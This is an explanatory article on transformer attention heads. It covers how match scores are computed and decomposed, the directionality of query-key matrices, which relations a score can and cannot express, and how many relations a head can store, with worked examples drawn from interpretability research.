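# What attention heads can and cannot express about the relations between tokens

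## How an attention head works

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. For each word, the head scores how well the available words match it, turns the scores into weights, and collects information from those words in proportion to their weights.

Attention is older than the transformer. Early neural translation systems encoded a whole source sentence as one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead had the system search the source sentence again for each word it produced. A small network scored how well each source position matched the coming output word, and the system averaged the source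 positions with weights based on those scores. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed the machinery that read a sentence word by word and made attention the only way to pass information between positions.

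### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. For every token position the model keeps one vector, 512 numbers long in the original transformer and up to tens of thousands in large models. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then reads the vector, computes an update from it and adds the update to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

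A layer consists of a set of attention heads and a feedforward network. The feedforward network processes each position separately, so information can move between positions only through the heads. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) shows why a model needs this information with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and the same sentence ending in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but its embedding is identical in both. The model can determine which one "it" refers to only by using information from other positions.

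Researchers often describe a residual stream vector as a sum of features. A feature is a direction in vector space that stands for some property, such as "plural noun" or "name of an aunt". Because vectors add, one position can carry many features, each with its own strength.

### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at the current position $i$, and $x_j$ for the vector at a position $j$ from which the head might take information. A head has four matrices of learned weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and applies the same four at every position. Three of them produce short vectors. Multiplying $x_i$ by $W_Q$ gives a query, $q_i$. Multiplying $x_j$ by $W_K$ gives a key, $k_j$, and multiplying it by $W_V$ gives a value, $v_j$.

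The query $q_i$ encodes what would count as a match for the current position $i$. The key $k_j$ is what the query is compared with at position $j$, and the value $v_j$ is what position $j$ contributes if the two match. Queries and keys have the same length $d_k$, called the head width, which is often 64 or 128. Values usually have that length too, but they don't have to.

A head computes queries and keys with separate matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so that it can match tokens that don't resemble each other. Jurafsky and Martin begin with a simpler version that compares $x_i$ with $x_j$ directly. In that version, the largest weight would tend to go to the current position, because a token resembles itself more than it resembles most other tokens. With separate matrices, training can shape $W_Q$ so that a pronoun yields a certain query, and $W_K$ so that nouns yield keys that match it.

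The head compares the two vectors by their dot product: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the square root of the head width gives the match score, which much of the literature calls the attention score or attention logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps scores in a similar range whatever the head's width. If the entries of queries and keys were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each product of two entries would have variance 1, and a sum of $d_k$ such products would have variance $d_k$. A typical dot product would then be about $\sqrt{d_k}$ in size, or 8 for a head of width 64. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax, the next step, into a region where its gradients nearly vanish, which leaves little signal for training. The calculation fits a network at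 the start of training better than a trained one, because a head is useful only once its queries and keys are no longer independent.

Before softmax, the head applies a causal mask, which sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$, so that position $i$ can draw only on itself and earlier positions. During training the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once, and without the mask a position could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

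Softmax then turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to one. It raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}}.$$

A masked score contributes $e^{-\infty} = 0$, so later tokens get no weight. The table of weights, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position, is the head's attention pattern. A picture of this table is called an attention map. When researchers say a head "attends to" a token, they mean the token's weight in this table is large.

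Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by the output matrix $W_O$ to bring it back to the length of the residual stream, and adds it there:

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

These formulas omit some details of real models, mainly constant bias terms and a normalization step that rescales $x_i$ before it enters the head. They also omit position encoding, which in many current models changes the queries and keys according to each token's position.

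### A head worked by hand

We can compute what one head adds at "it" in a text of three tokens, "chicken", "road" and "it". The head width is 4, so the scaling divides by 2, and the query at "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys and values below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Match score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
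| road | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| it | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is

$$0.67\,(1, 0) + 0.24\,(0, 1) + 0.09\,(1, 1) = (0.76,\ 0.33).$$

Suppose the residual stream has six numbers per position, and $W_O$ sends the first entry of this result to the fifth slot and the second entry to the sixth. Then the vector at "it" gains 0.76 in the fifth slot and 0.33 in the sixth, and its first four numbers don't change. Most of the added amount comes from "chicken", with less from "road" and very little from "it" itself.

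Without the division by 2, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and the weights about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The ranking would be the same, but much more of the weight would go to the top-scoring token. If the text continued with "was", this calculation would not change, because the mask removes "was" however well its key fits the query.

### Many heads side by side

For each position, a head produces one set of weights and uses them to compute a weighted average. If a verb's position needs information from both the subject and the adverb before the verb, a single head has to blend the two. Transformers therefore run several heads in each layer, each with its own four matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of width 64 in a model of width 512, which takes about as much computation as a single head of full width. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

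In the original description, the layer joins the results of all its heads end to end and multiplies the resulting vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products. So the heads of a layer work in parallel on the same residual stream, and each adds its own contribution. A head can't use the output of another head in its layer, but heads in later layers can, because that output is part of the stream they read.

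### The two matrices that summarize a head

Queries and keys are convenient for computation, but they drop out of the algebra. Substituting their definitions into the match score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The output can be rewritten in the same way. Multiplying each value by $W_O$ before summing doesn't change the result, so position $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues divide the head into a QK circuit, summarized by $W_{QK}$, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, summarized by $W_{OV}$, which determines what an attended token adds to the stream. Nobody runs a model this way, because multiplying the matrices out would be very slow, but the rewriting is still used for analysis. *Interpreting Language Model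 Parameters* (2026), for example, treats the query and key weights as a single matrix. Under the common rotary scheme, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, the score also varies with the distance between the tokens, but $W_{OV}$ remains one fixed matrix, as *RoVE* (2026) notes.

The single matrix makes it possible to write the score in terms of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that the score is bilinear, meaning linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ is held constant and the other way round. If $x_i$ is a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and $x_j$ a sum of features $f_n$ with strengths $b_n$, then

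$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \left( f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n \right).$$

Every pair of features, one from each position, makes its own contribution to the score. The bracket is a fixed number for a given head, positive if the pair raises the score and negative if it lowers it. (In practice such a decomposition into features leaves some of the vector unexplained, and the leftover contributes terms of its own.)

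In a model of width 512, $W_{QK}$ is a table of 512 by 512, or 262,144 numbers. That suggests more freedom than the head has. Its rank, the number of independent directions it uses, is at most the head width. The reason is visible in the dot product, which is a sum of $d_k$ terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{r=1}^{d_k} q_{ir}\, k_{jr}.$$

Each $q_{ir}$ and $k_{jr}$ measures $x_i$ and $x_j$, respectively, along one direction. With a width of 64, the comparison consists of 64 products, each multiplying one measurement of $x_i$ by one of $x_j$. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives this limit as the model width divided by the number of heads, which for the original transformer is 512 / 8 = 64. There, $x_j$ can change along at least 512 − 64 = 448 independent directions without changing the score. $W_{OV}$ is limited in the same way, because everything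 a head sends must first fit into a value vector.

### What "compatibility" means

The word "compatibility" comes from the 2017 paper, where Vaswani and colleagues define attention as a weighted sum of values, with each weight computed by "a compatibility function of the query with the corresponding key". The term is deliberately general and covers any formula that takes a query and a key and returns a number. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues preferred the dot product because fast matrix multiplication code already existed. They added the scaling because the unscaled dot product did worse than the small network for wide heads. A survey, *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019), lists these and other variants as "compatibility functions", and *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) still calls $s_{ij}$ the compatibility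 score.

An attention head's score measures how compatible two positions are under criteria learned in training and encoded in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Textbooks often call this "similarity", which can mislead, because the query of a pronoun can match the key of a noun even when the two tokens have little in common.

The score does not necessarily identify the relation between two tokens. In the worked example, "chicken" scored 2, which could mean that the head favours animate nouns, that it favours subjects, or that a strong match on one feature was partly offset by a weaker mismatch on another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem: the dot product returns a single number, "concealing *how* the two tokens interact". A researcher can work out from the vectors which features produced the number, but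 the head passes only a blend of the values to the model's later layers, not the score.

One question about a head is which relations between tokens its attention pattern can express, given that every relation has to pass through a low-rank comparison and then a softmax. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many distinct relations one layer can reliably encode for a fixed total width of keys. Another question is how detecting a match differs from sending content. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, observe that a standard head sends features of the attended token but does not explicitly send that token's relation to the token receiving them. For example, a head could correctly identify the noun that every pronoun refers to and still send only whether that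 noun is singular or plural.

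## Which relations between two tokens a match score can represent

A match score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. Each contribution is the product of the strengths of the two features and a weight that is fixed for the head. For feature $m$ at the query position and feature $n$ at the key position, this weight is

$$T_{mn} = \frac{f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

If each feature had its own coordinate in the residual stream, the weights would be the entries of $W_{QK}$ divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A score can express only those relations between two tokens that this table of weights can represent.

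A toy head with three features and invented weights shows most of the possibilities.

| | Key: pronoun | Key: noun | Key: plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: pronoun | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Query: noun | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query: plural | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each feature has strength 1 wherever it occurs. "They" is a pronoun and plural, and "dogs" is a noun and plural. With "they" as the query and "dogs" as the key, the pronoun-noun pair contributes 3 and the plural pair contributes 2, so the score is 5. "Dog" scores only 3 because it lacks the plural feature. An earlier "they" scores 1, with −1 from the pronoun-pronoun pair and 2 from the plural pair. With "dogs" as the query and "they" as the key, only the plural pair contributes, so the score is 2.

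### Pairs that raise the score

The 2 in the corner of the table raises the score when both tokens are plural, so it acts as a test for equality. A head that matches tokens sharing a property needs positive weights on the diagonal. Elhage and colleagues found this in the induction heads of a small two-layer model. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. This works because a head in the layer below has already copied each token's identity one position forward, so the key at each position represents the previous token. The induction head then only has to check whether that token is the same as the current one. In the QK circuits of these heads, nearly all the eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions) were positive, as expected of a matrix that matches tokens with themselves.

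The matching features can represent properties other than token identity, such as sound. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes an induction head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches by rhyme. At the word "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream". The query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represents a line break that follows an "ee" sound.

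Weights off the diagonal pair different things, like the pronoun and the noun in the toy head. Some pairings have more to do with how the model splits text than with language. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". Kamath and colleagues found a more linguistic pairing when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles "Aunt Sally". At "Sally", several heads attend to "Aunt" because a query feature for first names interacts with a key feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

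### Terms that depend on one token only

Some models add a constant vector, called a bias, to every query and every key. Leaving out the scaling, the dot product then has four terms:

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q \cdot W_K x_j + b_K \cdot W_Q x_i + b_Q \cdot b_K.$$

Only the first term depends on both tokens. The second depends on the key position alone, the third on the query position alone, and the last is a constant. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) shows that a score of this kind splits into a pair term, two one-sided terms and a constant in exactly one way.

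The key-only term lets a head favour certain tokens regardless of the query. Kamath and colleagues found examples in the heads that complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query bias interacts with general name features at the key position, so these heads attend more to names even when nothing about the current token makes a name relevant. The query-only term and the constant have no such effect because, for a given query, they add the same amount to every key's score, which doesn't change the softmax output.

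A high match score doesn't always reflect a relation between two tokens. A head may attend from "walked" to "Mary" because of how the two are related, or because it gives every name a high score.

### Relations with a direction

A match score can be asymmetric. In the toy head, "they" scores 5 with "dogs", but "dogs" scores 2 with "they". Many relations in language also run one way. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) illustrates this with the sentences "the river flooded the bank" and "the bank flooded the river". A symmetric score between "river" and "bank" is the same in both sentences, so it can represent that the words go together but not which one acts on the other. The causal mask doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the later token the query, and either word can come later.

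Separate query and key matrices make directional scores possible. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) examines what a head loses by using one matrix $W$ for both. If $z_i$ is the vector that $W$ produces from $x_i$, the score is $c\, z_i \cdot z_j$, where $c$ is a positive constant. This score is the same in both directions because the order of the factors in a dot product doesn't matter. A token's score with itself is $c\,\lVert z_i \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. A single feature's score with itself can't be negative either, so sharing a feature can't lower two tokens' score. Such a head could therefore have neither the one-way 3 nor the −1 in the toy table.

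Any $W_{QK}$ splits into a part that treats both directions alike and a part that reverses sign when the tokens trade places:

$$W_{QK} = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top\right), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^\top\right).$$

$S$ is the symmetric part and $A$ is the antisymmetric part. $S$ contributes the average of the scores in the two directions, and $A$ contributes half their difference. For "they" and "dogs", the average is 3.5 and half the difference is 1.5, so the scores are 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 one way and 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 the other way. $A$ contributes nothing when a feature is scored against itself, because swapping the two changes nothing. Whether a head attracts or repels tokens that share a feature therefore depends on $S$ alone.

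This split describes how a head compares content. If a model also rotates queries and keys according to position, even a symmetric $W_{QK}$ can give different scores in the two directions, because the rotation depends on which token comes first.

### How directional trained heads are

A head with random weights is already quite directional. If the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are independent random numbers, the symmetric part $S$ and the antisymmetric part $A$ each account for about half of the sum of squared entries of $W_{QK}$. Measurements of $S$ and $A$ in trained models are therefore meaningful only when compared with this even split.

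O'Desky measured 9,512 heads in fourteen language models that predict the next token, from GPT-2 to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. Most heads were more symmetric than random ones, with the proportion ranging from 76% to 99% across models. In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) split the scores themselves into a mutual part and a directional part, using six short texts and 1,776 heads in five models. The directional part was usually smaller. The median ratio of directional to mutual size was below 0.7 for the GPT-2 models and 0.39 for Pythia-410M. In GPT-2 Large, the directional part was larger in only 48 of 720 heads.

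Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, found that $W_{QK}$ is more symmetric in models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, than in next-token models. They explain that whenever token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$ to $W_{QK}$. In a fill-in model, token $i$ also helps to predict token $j$, which adds a similar multiple of $x_j x_i^\top$, and the sum of the two is roughly symmetric. In a next-token model, only the earlier token helps to predict the later one, so the second term is missing. Initializing fill-in models with symmetric matrices also sped up their training in most cases. Four-layer models initialized this way reached the final loss of ordinary ones in 26% to 73% fewer passes through the data, and twelve-layer models in 0% to 35% fewer.

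That argument explains why fill-in models are more symmetric than next-token models, but not why next-token models tend towards symmetry at all, which O'Desky lists as an open problem. The two sets of measurements also don't fully agree. The next-token models that Saponati and colleagues trained themselves ended up with hardly any symmetry, and with strong antisymmetric parts in the middle layers. This may be partly because they analysed one matrix per layer, while O'Desky analysed one per head.

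The directional part is smaller, but models depend on it. Jamil and Kapadia removed one part or the other from every head of GPT-2 Large and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 14.1 to 985 without the directional part and to 12,034 without the mutual part. Either removal makes the model useless, so GPT-2 Large needs both parts. The experiment is weaker evidence about which part matters more, because we would expect removing the larger part of the scores to do more damage.

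Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed the symmetric or antisymmetric part of one head at a time in GPT-2 small. The total damage over all heads was 6.7 times as large for the symmetric part as for the antisymmetric part. On ordinary text, no single head's antisymmetric part mattered much. On a test with repeated sequences, though, removing it from one induction head raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77, and removing it from a head that attends to the previous token raised the loss by about half. The relative size of a head's antisymmetric part did not predict whether removing it would do much damage.

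Size did relate to what heads do. In GPT-2, heads that attend to the previous token tended to be directional, and heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token tended to be symmetric. Li had predicted that induction heads would also be directional, but they tended to be symmetric. In hindsight this makes sense. An induction head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, which is a directional relation. But the head in the earlier layer has already handled the shift by one position, so the induction head only has to test for equality.

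Li also trained small two-layer models with a penalty that forced $W_{QK}$ to be symmetric. In models that add a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, induction took 2.9 times as many training steps to appear, but the models ended up just as capable. So a trained model can depend on directional weights even if a model trained differently would not need them.

### Every head can attract and repel

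The symmetric part determines what happens when two tokens share a feature, and half of its directions lower the score. O'Desky found that in all 9,512 heads, $S$ had exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and proved that this follows from how heads are built. A short way to see it is to score a token with itself. Its query $q$ and key $k$ satisfy

$$q \cdot k = \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert q + k \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert q - k \rVert^2.$$

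For a head of width 64, the first term is a sum of 64 squares and the second subtracts another 64. Each square depends only on the token's component along one direction. If these 128 directions are independent, which is almost always possible when the model is at least twice as wide as the head, $S$ has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues.

Every head has negative eigenvalues, so having them can't be what sets apart the GPT-2 head in which Migliarini found 33 among the 64 largest. Migliarini had suggested that these eigenvalues cause the head to suppress tokens like the current one. Training can change the size of the negative eigenvalues. By O'Desky's classification, the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 57.4% of heads, the negative ones outweigh the positive in 14.1%, and the two are close to balanced in 28.5%. The share of heads that lean negative differs a lot between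 models. It is 29.2% in the small GPT-2 but only 0.3% in OPT-350M. These figures describe the weights and can't be used to identify which features of real text lie along the negative directions.

### Why a head can't pick out "exactly one of the two"

For a fixed query, the score is linear in the key. Each feature at the key position adds an amount to the score that doesn't depend on which other features are present, so the score can't represent some preferences that sound simple.

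Suppose a head should attend to verbs with an agreement error, as in "the dogs barks". Let the verb's position carry two features, each on or off: "the subject is plural", which an earlier head has copied from the subject, and "the verb is plural". The verb disagrees with its subject when exactly one feature is on. Suppose the score is $s$ when both features are off, and that the subject feature adds $\alpha$ and the verb feature adds $\beta$.

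| Text | Subject plural | Verb plural | Error | Score of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog barks | no | no | no | $s$ |
| the dog bark | no | yes | yes | $s + \beta$ |
| the dogs barks | yes | no | yes | $s + \alpha$ |
| the dogs bark | yes | yes | no | $s + \alpha + \beta$ |

The two correct verbs have scores that add up to $2s + \alpha + \beta$, and so do the two incorrect ones. Writing 0 for off and 1 for on,

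$$s(00) + s(11) = s(01) + s(10).$$

If both errors scored higher than both correct verbs, the right side of the equation would be larger than the left. So whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, at least one correct verb scores as high as at least one incorrect verb. A wider head doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the width. Rotating queries and keys by position doesn't help either, since the score is still linear in the key at any given distance. However, the normalization step before the head rescales each vector by its length, so the two sums can differ unless the four vectors are rescaled equally.

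The limit no longer applies if an earlier layer has already computed the answer. A feedforward network isn't linear, so it can compute a third feature, "agreement error", which is on only in the two middle rows. The head can then give that feature a large weight and the other two a weight of zero. Something similar seems to happen when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that retrieve the answer rely on a "correct answer" feature at the token "1945". These heads needn't compare the year with the question, because earlier layers have already done so.

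The limit applies to two features at the same position. Across positions, the score multiplies features, and a head can express "exactly one of the two" without help. Let $a$ be 1 if the query token is plural and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ be the same for the key token. The score

$$s = a + b - 2ab$$

is 1 if the tokens differ in number and 0 if they agree. It needs one negative pair weight and two one-sided terms. A head can therefore attend to tokens that differ from the current one in number, but not to tokens whose own two features disagree.

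### How "both" can still come first

A head can rank a key with both features above all the others. With $s = 0$ and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the four scores are 0, 2, 2 and 4. It can't treat "both" as a category of its own, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4, because those scores don't satisfy the equation. A token with only one of the features always gets part of the score. Softmax enlarges the gap: if the text contains one token of each kind, they get about 1%, 10%, 10% and 78% of the attention.

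Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", after which the model must retrieve "Sue". They found that two matches contributed separately to the score. A query feature for "Mary" interacted with a key feature for "the token after Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions interacted with each other. The crossed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt", contributed little. "Sue" gets both contributions. Another aunt's name would get only the second, and a token that followed "Mary" in an unrelated sentence would get only the first.

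Because a match score adds up contributions, different features can also produce the same score. In the toy head, "dogs" gets a 5 for being a plural noun, but a singular noun with a noun feature of strength 1.67 would also get a 5. Looking at the query and key separately doesn't settle which features produced the score. Li points out that multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by its inverse transpose leaves every score the same, even though the numbers in the queries and keys change.

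### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues found a head in a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that shows how far compatibility can be from similarity. The tokens involved were mostly places, with some people and teams, but the head did not link things that belong together. In a test sentence with two footballers, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

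To test this systematically, they generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in a certain country, when one is actually elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, using short neutral sentences. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, then compared the queries with the keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

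| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country and its cities are somewhat similar, but the head's query and key matrices turn this similarity into a strongly negative match score. Foreign cities score close to zero. They seem to get the attention because the country's own cities score so low, not because the head detects that they are foreign. To express "somewhere else" this way, the head needs only one negative weight per country, between the country feature and itself, whereas positive weights would need an entry for every pair of different countries. A head that used the same matrix for queries and keys couldn't do this, because a feature's weight with itself would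 never be negative.

Conversely, a head can give similar keys to features that are unrelated in the residual stream. Another head in the same model helps select answers to multiple-choice questions. Its key matrix brings the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark content as relevant, although these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream.

Luger and colleagues think that suppressing members of the same set is only part of what the first head does with places, and that this part doesn't separate cleanly from the rest. When they went back to ordinary text with the pattern in mind, some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one out.

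One of the confusing examples fit once Luger and colleagues looked at features instead of words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The largest contribution to the score came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambia feature at the key. An earlier head had written the Zambia feature at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

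## How many relations one head can hold

The rank of $W_{QK}$ can't exceed the head width, but a head of width 64 can still store hundreds of separate relations, such as "France goes with Paris" and "Japan goes with Tokyo", because many relations can share the same dimensions. For some other kinds of matching, 64 dimensions are far too few, and adding more heads of the same width hardly helps.

### Relations as edges in a graph

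To count relations, Adler defines a task called Relational Graph Recognition, which starts from a list of $m$ items, such as the tokens of a vocabulary, and $m'$ directed edges between them. An edge from "France" to "Paris" means that a head at "France" should pick out "Paris". The edges never change, and the attention layer's weights have to store them. The layer then receives a context, which can be any subset of the items, and has to find which neighbors of each item in the context are also there. In the simplest version, a pair counts as an edge if its score in at least one head exceeds a threshold shared by all pairs.

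The budget is the total key dimension $D_K = h\,d_k$, the number of heads times their width, so one head of width 512 and eight heads of width 64 use the same budget. Adler mostly studies permutation graphs, where each item has exactly one outgoing and one incoming edge. If several heads do better than one on such a graph, the reason can't be that they attend to several targets at once.

A counting argument shows how small the budget can get. With 1,000 items and 1,000 edges, there are about $2^{11{,}400}$ possible graphs. A layer that can store any of them needs a different setting of its weights for each, so the weights must carry at least 11,400 bits. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together contain $2\,d_{\text{model}} D_K$ numbers, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream. If $d_{\text{model}}$ is 512 and each number carries one usable bit, the layer needs at least 12 key dimensions.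 In general,

$$D_K \;\ge\; c\,\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

for some constant $c$. Adler also proves this for weights of unlimited precision, provided that every score clears the threshold by a fixed margin and that weights and embeddings stay below a fixed size. A wider residual stream lowers the requirement because each key dimension then comes with more weights, and so with more room for storage.

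The bound applies to layers that must be able to store any graph, including graphs without a pattern. Relations with a pattern can need far fewer dimensions. A head that attends from any of 20 pronouns to any of 5,000 nouns covers 100,000 edges but needs only one dimension, where the query's pronoun feature is multiplied by the key's noun feature.

### A head that stores a thousand pairs

Adler also shows how to build a layer that stores a given graph. The simplest case assumes that every item has its own coordinate in the residual stream, so the head can give each item any query and any key. Each item's key is a random list of +1s and −1s, called its signature. Each item's query is the signature of its target, so the query of "France" is the key of "Paris".

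Without the usual scaling, a true match scores exactly $d_k$, because every ±1 entry is multiplied by itself. A mismatch is a sum of $d_k$ random +1s and −1s, which has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{d_k}$. Adler sets the threshold at half the score of a true match. The largest of $N$ mismatches stays below about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations. For 1,000 items, that gives the following numbers.

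| | Width 64 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a true match | 64 | 128 |
| Threshold | 32 | 64 |
| Standard deviation of a mismatch | 8 | 11.3 |
| Largest mismatch for one query (about 1,000 pairs) | 30 | 42 |
| Largest mismatch for all queries (about 1,000,000 pairs) | 42 | 59 |

These are upper estimates. At width 64, the largest mismatch is typically about 26 for one query and 36 to 38 for all of them. For a single query, there is only a 4% chance that some wrong key reaches the threshold, but over all queries we expect about 39 wrong pairs to reach it. At width 128, the chance that any wrong pair reaches it is about 0.3%.

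The estimate drops below the threshold once $d_k$ exceeds $16 \ln m$, which is 111 for $m = 1{,}000$ items. The required width grows with the logarithm of $m$, so doubling the number of items adds only about 11 dimensions.

Even at width 64, the correct key scores highest for every query, since no wrong key scores close to 64. The head needs the extra width only because a single threshold has to work for all pairs, including in contexts where the correct key is missing.

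### Why ranking needs less than full rank

We can write a relation as a table with a 1 for each edge and a 0 everywhere else. For a permutation of 1,000 items, this table has rank 1,000. A head of width 128 can't reproduce it exactly, because the head's table of scores has rank at most 128. But the head only needs the right entry in each row to be larger than the others. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025), a study of how attention layers memorize databases, illustrates this with a low-rank table that has ones on the diagonal and smaller numbers elsewhere.

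In principle, two dimensions are enough for any number of items. For example, 1,000 keys can be spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with each query pointing at its target's key. The right key then scores 1 and every other key scores less, but the keys next to it score 0.99998. The head would have to multiply all scores by about 50,000 to get a gap of 1, and small errors in the vectors would change the ranking. Random signatures use more dimensions, but they leave a wide gap between the right key's score and the others.

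So the number of dimensions needed depends on how the scores will be used. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), which studies search systems that compare queries and documents by dot product, defines a separate minimum dimension for each of three tasks: reproducing a given table of scores, ranking relevant documents first, and separating relevant from irrelevant documents with a single threshold. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) shows that, for one specially constructed family of tables, matching the scores exactly takes rank $k$. A rank about a third lower is enough to approximate the attention pattern that remains when softmax puts almost all the weight on the top scores.

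*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on head width, uses a much stricter standard: a head must be able to produce any attention pattern, with exactly the right weight in every cell. The paper proves that a head can do this if its width is at least the number of tokens in the text and the tokens' vectors are linearly independent. For narrower heads, there are texts and patterns that no learned weights can match. The paper calls this limit the low-rank bottleneck and proposes making heads as wide as the text is long.

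Their experiments gave the idea some support. In BERT-large, whose residual stream has width 1,024, increasing the number of heads from 8 to 32 reduces the width of each head from 128 to 32 without changing the number of parameters. The F1 score on a question-answering test fell slightly, from 90.89 to 90.45, as did accuracy on an inference test, from 85.0% to 84.4%. Developers didn't adopt the proposal, and current models process texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens with heads of width about 128. They can do this because useful attention patterns are rarely arbitrary. In most, each token attends to only a few others.

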